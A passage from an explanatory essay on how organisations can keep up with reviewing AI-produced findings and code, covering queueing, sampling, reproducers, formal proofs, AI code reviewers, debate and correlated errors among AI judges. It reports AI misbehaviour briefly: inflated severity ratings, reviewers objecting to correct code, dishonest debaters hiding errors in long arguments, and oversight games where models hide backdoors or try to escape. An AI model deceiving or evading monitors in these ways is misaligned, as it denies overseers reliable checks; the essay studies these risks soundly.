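| Threshold depends on the queue and drift | 26.05 | 2.54% |

Most of this gap probably comes from a poorly chosen fixed threshold. Under that policy, reviewers had an average of only 0.22 tasks on hand. By Little's law, they were receiving less than 3% of the tasks and were idle about 95% of the time. A fixed threshold of 0.3 would have sent them 42% of the tasks, which they could have handled. With the simulation's inputs, the standard queueing formulas give that policy a cost of about 23 a minute. This is lower than any figure in the table, if those figures are costs per minute, as they appear to be. The paper also gives the capacity of five reviewers who each handle 1.2 tasks a minute as 7.5, when it should be 6.

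The simulation is therefore poor evidence that a moving threshold saves much. The argument for moving the threshold with the queue does not depend on the simulation, and neither does the paper's other main result, about the limits of any threshold. Suppose that an AI system produces 500 outputs a week, that 10% are too risky to use unchecked, and that reviewers can check 40. Under any routing rule, ten risky outputs a week must join a growing backlog or go into use without review. The team has to add reviewers, reduce the output or accept more risk.

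A different approach is to learn where human checks are most useful while doing them. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies companies that use AI to predict things such as survey answers, then collect some human answers to correct the predictions. A company with many questions and a fixed budget must decide how many human answers, or labels, to buy for each.

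Let *A* measure how much the human answers still vary after the AI prediction has explained what it can. With *n* labels, the squared error of the estimate is about *A* ÷ *n*, and one more label reduces it by about *A* ÷ *n*². If the question has importance *w* and each label costs *c*, the gain per unit of money is *wA* ÷ (*cn*²). The company spends its budget best when this gain is equal for every question, which means buying labels in proportion to

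√(*wA* ÷ *c*).

This is Neyman's rule, from 1934. A question with four times the remaining variation should get twice as many labels.

The company doesn't know *A* at the start, so Ye and colleagues' method estimates it from the labels as they arrive and favours questions where *A* might still be large. In a synthetic test, the method matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer labels. On a real survey with 68 questions, it needed up to 4.5% fewer.

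The second figure is small, even though *A* varied tenfold across the survey. The square root shrinks a tenfold difference in variation to about a threefold difference in labels, so an equal split is close to the best one. The gains were larger in constructed cases where importance, cost and difficulty all varied, with errors up to 40% lower. Reviewing AI findings may be more like those cases, since a flaw in a login system matters far more than one in a demo program. The method is designed to estimate averages, so it could help a team work out how often each of its AI agents makes mistakes, but it would not pick out the one dangerous code change in a batch.

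### Sampling what nobody reviewed

A team that reviews only high-scoring outputs may never find out if others were wrongly scored low, because it doesn't review them. It can catch some of these mistakes by also checking a random sample of the low-scoring outputs.

If 1% of the skipped outputs are wrong, the chance that *n* random checks find no error is 0.99^*n*, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. So after about 300 clean checks, a team can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. At half an hour each, these checks would take 150 hours. If they turn up one error, the team needs about 470 checks in total, with no second error, to support the same claim. These figures hold only if the checkers notice every error. If they notice only 80%, they need 373 clean checks.

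The sample must come from the same process as the outputs the team wants to vouch for. A new model, or an old model on a new kind of task, may have a different error rate, so earlier checks are weak evidence of its accuracy.

Random checks are also weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose a team skips 100,000 outputs a year and one in 10,000 would cause a catastrophe. That means ten catastrophes a year, but 300 random checks have only a 3% chance of including any of the outputs that would cause them. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the team would need to check about 30,000 outputs and find no catastrophic ones. The team would do better to have a person review every output that could do great harm, whatever its score, and to use random checks to measure ordinary errors.

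### Wrong scores, inflated claims and endless waits

Every ranking contains mistakes. CISA's catalogue, for instance, is often late. VulnCheck added 54 newly exploited flaws to its own list in September 2025, and 42 of them were not in CISA's catalogue at the start of October (VulnCheck, 2025). EPSS relies on past attacks, which are a poor guide if AI tools let attackers use flaws that once took too much skill or time.

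Mistakes like these are a reason to combine several signals and to take random samples from the bottom of the list. They are a weaker reason to go back to reviewing findings in order of arrival, which is also a ranking but uses no information about danger. Even a poor score works better than order of arrival if dangerous findings get high scores more often than harmless ones do. The exception is a score that an attacker can manipulate, for instance by making a harmful code change look routine.

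Exaggerated severity ratings do more damage than ordinary mistakes because they give priority to less urgent findings, which then delay the urgent ones. Claude, for instance, rates far more flaws high or critical than maintainers do. In the reviewer's queue described earlier, urgent findings wait two hours if 10% of the work has priority and nine and a half hours if 90% does.

The person who receives the report should therefore decide its rank. The recipient can also track how often each sender's ratings are upheld and discount future ratings to match. Since reviewers upheld only about 62% of Claude's high and critical ratings, a maintainer might give such a report about 62% of the weight of one from a sender who is always right. This makes ratings from different senders comparable, but it cannot rank one sender's reports if nearly all of them have the same rating. To rank those, a maintainer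 could let each sender mark only a few reports a month as urgent, which would force the sender to choose among them.

Answers to factual questions are harder to exaggerate than a general severity rating. A reviewer can check whether an attack needs a password more easily than whether a flaw deserves a severity score of 9. NIST used to provide an outside check on severity by scoring every CVE itself, but it no longer routinely does so when the organisation that submitted the CVE has already provided a score.

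Low-ranked findings may also wait forever. A common remedy is to raise a finding's priority as it ages. Baltruschat and colleagues tested a version that moved any X-ray that had waited too long to the top of the list. This cut the longest wait for a report on a collapsed lung from 1,293 minutes to 979. The cμ rule also gives minor findings some protection, because one that takes five minutes can rank above a serious finding that takes a week.

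Ageing works only if the team can keep up overall. When utilisation stays above 1, more and more findings pass the age limit, until nearly all are overdue and the team is back to working in order of arrival. An overloaded team does better to reserve a fixed share of its hours, perhaps a tenth, for old and low-ranked findings, and to tell submitters when it closes the rest of these unread. Submitters with new evidence can then ask the team to reconsider.

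## The case for making findings cheap to check

Ranking findings changes the order in which reviewers check them, but not how long each check takes. Checks can be shortened by requiring whoever produces a finding to send evidence that the recipient can verify quickly. The finder can usually produce that evidence more easily than the recipient can. For example, someone who has just watched a program crash has the right version installed and knows which input caused the crash, while a maintainer who receives only a description has to recreate the setup and find the input.

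Requiring a working reproducer with each report also stops false findings before they reach anyone. Suppose a scanner turns up 100 suspected flaws, 20 of them real, and a maintainer needs half an hour to check each from a description. Checking them all takes 50 hours. With the requirement, the maintainer receives only 20 reports. If each reproducer takes ten minutes to run and read, checking them takes three hours and twenty minutes. Most of the saving, 40 hours, comes from not having to check the 80 false reports. The finder has to try to write a reproducer for all 100 suspected flaws, but an AI system can do most of that work.

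This assumes that the finder can demonstrate every real flaw and never produces a convincing demonstration of a false one. Neither is quite true.

### From a summary to a tested patch

The kinds of evidence form a rough ladder:

| Evidence | What it settles | What it leaves open | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | What the finder believes is wrong | Whether it is true | The recipient does nearly all the checking |
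| Reproducer | The software behaves this way on this input | Whether the behaviour is a flaw, and whether it matters | The finder builds it and the recipient runs it |
| Failing test | The software breaks a stated expectation | Whether the expectation is right | The finder writes it and the project maintains it |
| Tested patch | A particular change stops the failure | Whether it cures the cause or breaks something else | The finder drafts it and the maintainer answers for it |
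| Machine-checked proof | A statement holds in every case it covers | Whether it is the right statement | The prover pays for the proof and the recipient studies the statement |

In April 2026, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes and other server software, published a guide to what to send in a vulnerability report. Stenberg wrote another that year, *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, based on his experience with curl.

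Stenberg asks for a short, human-written introduction that summarizes the flaw. He calls it a "reality-check", because a reporter who cannot write it has not understood the flaw.

Both guides also call for a demonstration. Stenberg points out that the curl team needs a reproducer anyway, since it becomes a test for the fix, so a report without one leaves the maintainers to write it. CNCF goes further and asks for a working exploit, code that shows an attacker could use the flaw, and tells reporters that anything less will get low priority.

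Some demonstrations are worthless. CNCF has seen exploits that do not compile, and others that attack a copy of the project's code instead of the project itself. AI models often attack a copy because it is easier, but the copy may lack a check that the real program makes first. CNCF therefore takes such an exploit as a hint that the real program is safe.

A failing test specifies what the software should have done, so a computer can check whether a fix works and whether the flaw later returns. But a unit test, which typically calls one function by itself, can be weaker than a reproducer because the function may fail on data that the rest of the program would never pass to it. CNCF rejects exploits that are "just a unit test".

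In their guides, CNCF and Stenberg also ask for a patch. CNCF wants finders to test that the patch stops the problem, but warns that maintainers may write a different one. Stenberg expects such patches to be imperfect, but still finds it valuable to get 80% of the way to a fix.

### What a proof checker verifies

One bad input is enough to show that a program has a flaw, but ruling out flaws by testing would require trying every possible input. There are about 10²⁴ possible inputs just ten bytes long, and trying them all at a million a second would take 38 billion years. Someone who wants reviewers to accept new code without reading it needs stronger evidence than tests, and the strongest is a computer-checked proof.

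Lean is a language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small part of it, the kernel, goes through a proof and rejects it unless every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. The outcome doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how many attempts failed before it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof-writing one of the best uses for language models because if a model invents nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. He would much rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it.

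The reader still has to check what the proof assumes. An axiom in Lean is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof, so a careless or dishonest author could prove almost anything by adding the right one. When the Ethereum Foundation examined Lean proofs about a system called SP1, it listed what they assumed as well as what they proved. Lean could not check some of these assumptions, such as that the authors had correctly translated the official description of a processor.

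In mathematics, software that checks proofs can save people a lot of reading. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Claude's version has 13 million lines, but nobody needs to read them because it is written in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. A reader who trusts Lean only has to confirm that the final statement is Fermat's (aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is a whole number above 2) and that the proof uses only the standard axioms, which doesn't take long for someone who knows Lean.

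### An enormous theorem and 123 libraries

The classification of finite simple groups is a much harder test. It lists all the building blocks of finite groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof as 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

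Formalizing the classification of finite simple groups in Lean exposed problems in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints and dropped conditions, but 34 were more noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, writes that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, proved it a different way. The faulty argument had made it into the published record, but Lean's checks prevented the agents from repeating it.

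The classification of finite simple groups leaves more for a reader to check than Fermat's Last Theorem does, because its statement is longer. It lists 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions, and someone has to confirm that the Lean definition of each one matches what mathematicians mean by it. That is still far less work than reading the 15,000-page proof.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest example so far in software. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on generated inputs to find crashes. The result was 180 million lines of proofs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

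According to OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site, the project automatically converted existing OSS-Fuzz tests into formal statements, which Claude then proved using Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. Claude therefore did not need a new specification for each library. A test that once tried many inputs became a claim about all inputs up to 64 MB. This was a good choice for reviewers, because few would dispute that a library should not crash, and they do not have to study 123 separate definitions of correct behaviour.

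The guarantees don't cover all the code in the 123 libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 places where the tests enter the code, so they exclude functions the tests never reach. They also apply to a modelled version of Linux on RISC-V, a type of processor few servers use. The choice of processor may soon matter less, since Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof covering a whole program on x86, the type found in most PCs and servers. Even where the guarantees apply, a library can still return wrong answers without crashing.

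Proving that answers are right requires a longer statement of what is being proved. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof rests on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which describe the desired properties and the processor's behaviour. An expert reading 200 lines an hour would need 130 hours to read the trusted lines and more than fifteen years of full-time work to read the whole proof. Even 130 hours is more expert attention than most pull requests get.

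### Whether it is the right statement

A proof checker cannot verify that a formal model matches the real program, or that the statement being proved is the one people wanted. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that getting these right has become the hard part now that AI systems can write the proofs.

In one example, an AI system had to translate a deliberately wrong piece of algebra into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The system declared *x* to be a natural number (a non-negative whole number). No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic "if A, then B" counts as true when A is impossible, so the false claim became provable. A reviewer who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof could not have told whether the algebra was correct.

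A formal description of a program can go wrong in a similar way. Researchers asked Claude to write one of how the database etcd implements Raft, a published method for keeping copies of data in agreement. Claude essentially returned the description from the original Raft paper. Tolmach and Klaus write that it passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but around 46% for agreement with the code.

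How often the statement is wrong depends on the task. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that wrote graduate-level mathematical statements, of which 89.5% compiled but only 60.5% were faithful, so about a third of those that compiled had the wrong meaning. On a set of programming problems, Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8%, according to a summary by ScienceToStartup. A stricter automatic comparison accepted 81.3%, which would still leave a reviewer with nearly one doubtful specification in five.

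Human experts make these mistakes too. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) examines a cryptographic library from Cryspen, a company known for verified software. The formal specification for one encryption standard had computed a different function from the standard itself since the specification's first version in August 2024. The claim that the code matched the specification was "admitted", meaning the proof checker was set to accept it without proof. Yet the project's status page listed that part as verified.

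In Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, a developer of a partly verified library says that bugs over the past decade have repeatedly turned up in unverified parts, such as the code that connects the library to its users, while large verified parts stayed free of them. A reviewer therefore has to know where the verified part ends. A reviewer can't rely on the label "formally verified" for this, because people use it for many different things, as Keles (2026) complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*.

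Ordinary testing can make a formal model of a program easier to check, because a team can run the model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude translate functions of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean. They tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before anyone tried to prove anything about it. By November the project had covered 16% of CPython and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the program or corrupt its memory. The project makes the code easier to trust, but it also gives maintainers more findings to deal with.

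A correct proof of the right statement may also change very little. Mathematicians already accepted Fermat's Last Theorem before Claude's proof. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the theorem says we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's proof, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

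### Forty-five findings about curl

The same question, whether a true finding matters, took up much of curl's November. Early on the 5th, Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent the project 45 suspected vulnerabilities, each with a reproducer and many with a suggested patch. *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
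| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of the scanner's 45 findings, 41 were real problems and five were vulnerabilities. Part of that gap comes from curl's stricter standard for vulnerabilities. The scanner also did not overstate severity by much. It rated 44 of the findings LOW and one MEDIUM, which curl lowered to LOW.

The reproducers could not show whether these problems would harm anyone, and Stenberg writes that AI tools tend to find bugs no user has run into. The maintainers "worked fiercely" for days to judge the findings. When he wrote, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed, and he was wondering whether curl should stay in the programme if the findings remained so trivial.

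The wrong finding described curl's correct behaviour as a flaw, and the change it recommended would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to prevent. Only someone who knew what curl was supposed to do could have spotted the error.

Finders could take on some of this judgement if projects wrote down what they care about. CNCF advises every project to publish a *threat model*, which states which attacks the software should withstand and which kinds of bug do not count as vulnerabilities. For example, if a program already requires full control of the machine, using that control is not a vulnerability. CNCF wants finders to give this document to their scanners, and to dispute the document if they disagree with it instead of reporting a bug that it excludes.

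A threat model works best for whole categories of bug. It would probably help less with bugs that depend on odd combinations of options, which curl's team has to judge one at a time. The team could also shift that work to reporters by asking them to name an existing application that the flaw affects. An AI system could search public code for an example, though it would miss private software.

### Findings that are hard to demonstrate

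Strict evidence rules can exclude true findings. The clearest cases are logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. A website that shows one customer another customer's invoice does not crash, and the page looks normal to an automatic tool. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that these tools detect. Flaws that depend on exact timing or rare hardware are also hard to demonstrate, because the maintainer may run the reproducer a hundred times and see nothing.

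CNCF demands a full exploit, which is harder to produce than the reproducer curl requests. CNCF concedes that AI models may refuse to write exploits and tells finders to write their own in that case, which favours people who have the skill. The demand can also waste effort. Mozilla, for example, avoids this work by rating crashes without building exploits.

The usual reply is that AI can now produce the evidence too. Stenberg says that building a reproducer used to be a very complicated part of a reporter's work and is now "just a prompt or two". AI can also produce more elaborate evidence. Dahlgren (2026), in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, describes how the security firm Trail of Bits prepared to review Miden, a system with its own programming language and almost no tools for examining it. The firm's AI agents built the tools and a formal model in Lean, which led to 95 machine-checked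 proofs and exposed a flaw that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal users' money. But the preparation took six months, and a volunteer with one suspicion can't spend as long on it as a professional firm can.

The reply is strong for crashes and memory errors, and it affects how a maintainer should treat a report without a working reproducer. The easier real flaws are to demonstrate, the more likely such a report is to be false. Suppose half of all reports describe real flaws, and false ones never come with a working reproducer. If finders can demonstrate only half of the real flaws, a report without a reproducer still has a one in three chance of being true. If they can demonstrate 95% of them, the chance falls to about one in 21.

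For logic and timing bugs, the first figure is probably closer, so applying one rule to every kind of flaw would discard too many true reports. Giving reports without evidence a low priority, as CNCF does, is better than rejecting them, as long as someone eventually reads a few of them. A project could also accept different evidence for logic bugs, such as a test that encodes the broken rule, with a reference to the documentation that supports the rule.

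A model that can write a real reproducer can also write a misleading one, and the false curl report of May 2025 included an invented debugger session. The recipient therefore has to run the reproducer against the real software, on an isolated machine in case it is an attack. Requiring evidence also used to limit the number of reports, because writing a good reproducer took skilled work. Now that a model can write one from a prompt or two, the requirement still keeps out many false findings but does little to limit how many true ones arrive.

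## The case for letting AI systems do the reviewing

A reproducer makes each check shorter, but a person still has to do it. Supporters of AI review think that any method that needs a person for every check must eventually fail, because computing power grows much faster than the number of qualified reviewers.

Wang and two colleagues report in *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026) that Anthropic's main code repository took in about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. If each review took half an hour, 30,000 changes would keep 1,875 people busy for an eight-hour day. No company can hire twelve times as many reviewers over one summer, but it may be able to buy twelve times as much computing. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) puts the average cost of an automated review at $15 to $25, while half an hour of an engineer's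 time would cost $50 at $100 an hour.

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz sets the goal that people's ability to verify code should grow as fast as AI's ability to produce it. Trębacz calls the alternative the "oh no zone", where nobody has reliable control.

People would still set the standards. A team might decide once that no program may store card numbers, and AI reviewers would then check every change against that rule. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) recommends this division because changes far outnumber such decisions. Supporters of AI review would also have people audit the AI reviewers by verifying them on a sample, and then rely on them. Naito, who argues for limits, assumes that somebody must verify the AI tool's verdict on each finding.

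### Critique, debate and chains of supervisors

The simplest method is critique, in which one model produces an answer, such as a code change, and a second model points out any flaw it finds. A person then checks only that flaw. Many people who would never find a bug in a thousand lines of code can confirm one when shown the line. Developers can also train the second model by rewarding it for flaws that people confirm.

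Critique has two weaknesses. If the critic finds nothing, the person can't tell whether the work is sound or the critic missed something. And a critic rewarded for convincing people may learn to make harmless code sound dangerous.

Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, deals with the second weakness by giving the critic an opponent. Suppose one model argues that a code change is safe, another argues that it isn't, and each can answer the other's points. The critic claims that an attacker could get past the password check. The defender replies that an earlier line blocks the attack, and the critic answers that the line runs too late. The dispute is now about which of two lines runs first, and a judge can settle that without understanding the whole program. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so that honest debaters win even when they know far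 more than the judge.

A dishonest debater can try to avoid losing by giving a very long argument with an error hidden in it. An honest opponent may know the conclusion is false and still be unable to find the error. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* cites mathematical research on when debate can still work despite such arguments.

A third approach is to build a chain of supervision, in which people use a weak model they trust to supervise a slightly stronger one. Once they trust the stronger model, they use it to supervise the next, and so on. Leike and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2018 called recursive reward modelling, in which models that have learned to predict human preferences give feedback to other models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several related ideas, including experiments that test whether a strong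 model can outperform the weaker one that supplied its training labels.

Early results were encouraging but mixed. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote better critiques but also gave answers that were harder to critique. Experiments in 2023 and 2024 found that debate could help a judge without access to the source text.

### How well weak supervisors do

The 2025 work on scaling laws measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games, each between a guard and an opponent trying to defeat oversight. They rated each model's skill in both roles on the Elo scale used in chess. If the guard has rating *G* and the opponent has rating *H*, the guard's chance of winning is

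1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*) ÷ 400)).

A guard 400 points behind therefore wins about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues then compared skill at each game with general ability, for which they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. From the fitted lines, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points above the guard in general ability, using the best number of links in the chain:

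| Game | What the guard must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---:|
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which of six players is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the rest, but a judge could be right 50% of the time by guessing. The trend in debate is more hopeful, since on most question sets stronger judges did better and stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, however, greater ability helped the attacker more than the guard.

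The backdoor estimate is probably too pessimistic for the models in the experiment. Even the strongest attackers won little more than half their games against the weakest guards, so the 10% figure evidently comes from extending the fitted lines beyond the games played. The stronger attackers more often wrote a backdoor that worked, but they weren't better at hiding it. On the other hand, the experiment's backdoors were often obvious to people, and real attacks can be spread over many files.

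The same formula shows what a chain can achieve. Suppose the model to be supervised is 800 points above the trusted one, the guard has a 400-point advantage when the two sides are equally able, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. With a single link, the guard is 400 points behind. If the gap is split into four links of 200 points, the guard at each link is 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time, but the chain works only if all four guards win.

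| Links in the chain | Guard's chance at each link | Chance that the whole chain holds |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Four links nearly quadruple the chance of success, but the chain still fails two times in three. More links make each step easier but add places where the chain can break. If the game did not favour guards, a single link would be best, with a success rate of 1%. The calculation treats the links as independent, so the estimate could be well off if the same flaw can get past several guards.

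Two experiments from 2026 tested who benefits from debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared judges' answers before and after they read the arguments, on questions chosen so that the judges would not already know the answers. Human judges became more accurate after a debate. When a single expert argued for one answer, their accuracy did not really change (51.25% before, 48.75% after). When weaker AI models were the judges, debate sometimes improved their verdicts significantly and sometimes made them worse.

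*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found a more favourable result for AI judges. It tested whether a weak model could label a stronger model's answers more accurately after a debate, for use in training. The two findings are compatible, since the first experiment also found settings in which weak AI judges benefited. But they suggest that people should test debate with a given AI judge before assuming it will work.

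Debate with a human judge mainly helps with findings that are too difficult for people to check. It does little to help people handle a large number of findings, since the judge has to read the arguments as well as the answer. To handle 30,000 changes a day, AI systems would have to judge most of the debates, and the evidence for debate with AI judges is weaker. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production. The methods these companies use every day are closer to critique.

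### AI code reviewers in daily use

OpenAI has an AI reviewer check every internal pull request. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the reviewer can search the whole code repository and run the code. An earlier approach that showed the model only the changed lines raised more false alarms.

They chose to let the reviewer miss some errors so that engineers would trust its comments. A comment is worth making only if this sum is positive:

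P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that checking a comment takes 15 minutes and a false alarm does as much harm as losing another 15. If fixing a serious bug early saves three hours, the reviewer should mention it when there is more than a 15% chance that the bug is real. If fixing a minor bug early saves half an hour, the threshold is 67%. The reviewer should therefore leave out a minor bug that it rates as 50% likely to be real, so some of the real bugs missing from its review will be ones it found but did not report.

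Anthropic made a different choice. Its product sends a team of agents to look for bugs in parallel, has agents verify what they find, and takes about 20 minutes on average. OpenAI also uses AI reviewers for agents' actions. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a separate agent that decides whether OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, may do something outside its restricted workspace, such as contact a website. The companies' accounts give these results:

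| System | Share flagged | What happened to the flags | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's code reviewer, 2025 | 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex | 46% of comments led to a code change, against 53% on human-written code | No overall rate; it missed more known bugs in Codex's code than in human code |
| Anthropic's Code Review, 2026 | 84% of pull requests over 1,000 lines and 31% of those under 50 | Engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings incorrect | No rate given |
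| OpenAI's Auto-review, 2026 | About 1% of the actions it reviewed | Codex found an acceptable alternative in more than half of cases | 9.7% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its task |

AI reviewers find real problems. At Anthropic, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. One comment concerned a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a live service's login system. The engineer said they would not have caught it.

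The acceptance figures are harder to interpret. An engineer who ignores a wrong comment may never mark it as incorrect, so Anthropic's 1% is probably too low. At OpenAI, more than half of the comments on Codex's work led to no change, though some of those were presumably correct but not worth acting on. Neither figure measures how many errors the reviewer missed. OpenAI's test for missed errors used only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it could not include any that both people and AI had overlooked.

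AI reviewers also object to correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models systematically tend to do this when judging whether code meets its requirements, and that more elaborate instructions can make it worse. An author who acts on a wrong objection may break working code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request on the Claude Code team, which builds Anthropic's coding agent, went through more than fifty rounds of AI review overnight. The reviewer was focusing mostly on code that predated the change.

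That team has gone furthest in replacing human reading of code. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code. Before a pull request opens, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the change. More agents then look for bugs and vote on each other's findings, and there is a separate security review. Another program classifies the change by risk, which determines whether two people, one person or nobody must approve it. In March, Anthropic had said that its Code Review product left approval to humans.

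From June to September, the number of pull requests the team merged more than doubled, while the share it later had to reverse fell by more than 40%. This is the best evidence for the approach, because reversals reflect what happened after the team merged the code. But twice as many changes with a 40% lower reversal rate would still mean a fifth more reversals (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The team can also repair a bad change or switch it off without reversing it, so reversals don't capture every error. And some of the improvement may have come from Claude writing better code.

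### When two reviewers miss the same error

If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of errors (0.1 × 0.1) will get past both. This is why adding a second reviewer seems so useful. But two AI reviewers may have learned from similar data and tend to miss the same kinds of errors, in which case more than 1% would get past both.

Let *m* be the share of errors that each reviewer misses, and *b* the share that both miss. Independent reviewers would both miss *m*². If they always missed the same errors, both would miss *m*. The correlation *r* measures how far *b* lies between these two values:

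*r* = (*b* − *m*²) ÷ (*m* − *m*²).

Rearranging gives

*b* = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

With *m* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5, this comes to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. So 5.5% of the errors get past both reviewers, more than five times as many as if the reviewers were independent. The second reviewer catches 90% of all errors but only 45% of those the first one missed.

More accurate reviewers do not solve this. If each reviewer misses only 1% of errors and the correlation between their misses is still 0.5, the second misses about half of the errors the first missed. Together they let through one error in 200, compared with one in 10,000 if their misses were independent.

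Using the same model to write and review code is common, but it makes shared mistakes more likely. In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). OpenAI's code generator and reviewer also share an underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to evade its own checks, but say they have no clean way to measure this.

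Several studies have measured how strongly models' errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave about 1,000 items to nine AI judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, while the expected number would have been less than one if their errors were independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and instructions to check labels for online shopping. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The last column below shows what each correlation would mean for two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors.

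| Study | Correlation of errors | Share both would miss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independent reviewers | 0 | 1.0% |
| *SynthAVE*, different model families | 0.34 | 4.1% |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| *SynthAVE*, same model family | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.77 | 7.9% |

None of these studies tested code review, so the last column is only a guide. The forecasting figure is probably the least relevant, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from other research that used different questions.

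Adding more judges helps surprisingly little. A panel of *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r* is worth about

*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]

independent judges. The nine judges were worth 2.2 and the 21 were worth 2.6. However large the panel, its worth can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*, which is 2.8 for a correlation of 0.36, the average in *SynthAVE*. The panel of 21 was still more accurate than any single member, so voting is useful. A company just shouldn't treat 21 approvals as 21 separate pieces of evidence.

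Better models may share even more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guesses. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this, because when the key is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that shared mistakes will disappear as models improve.

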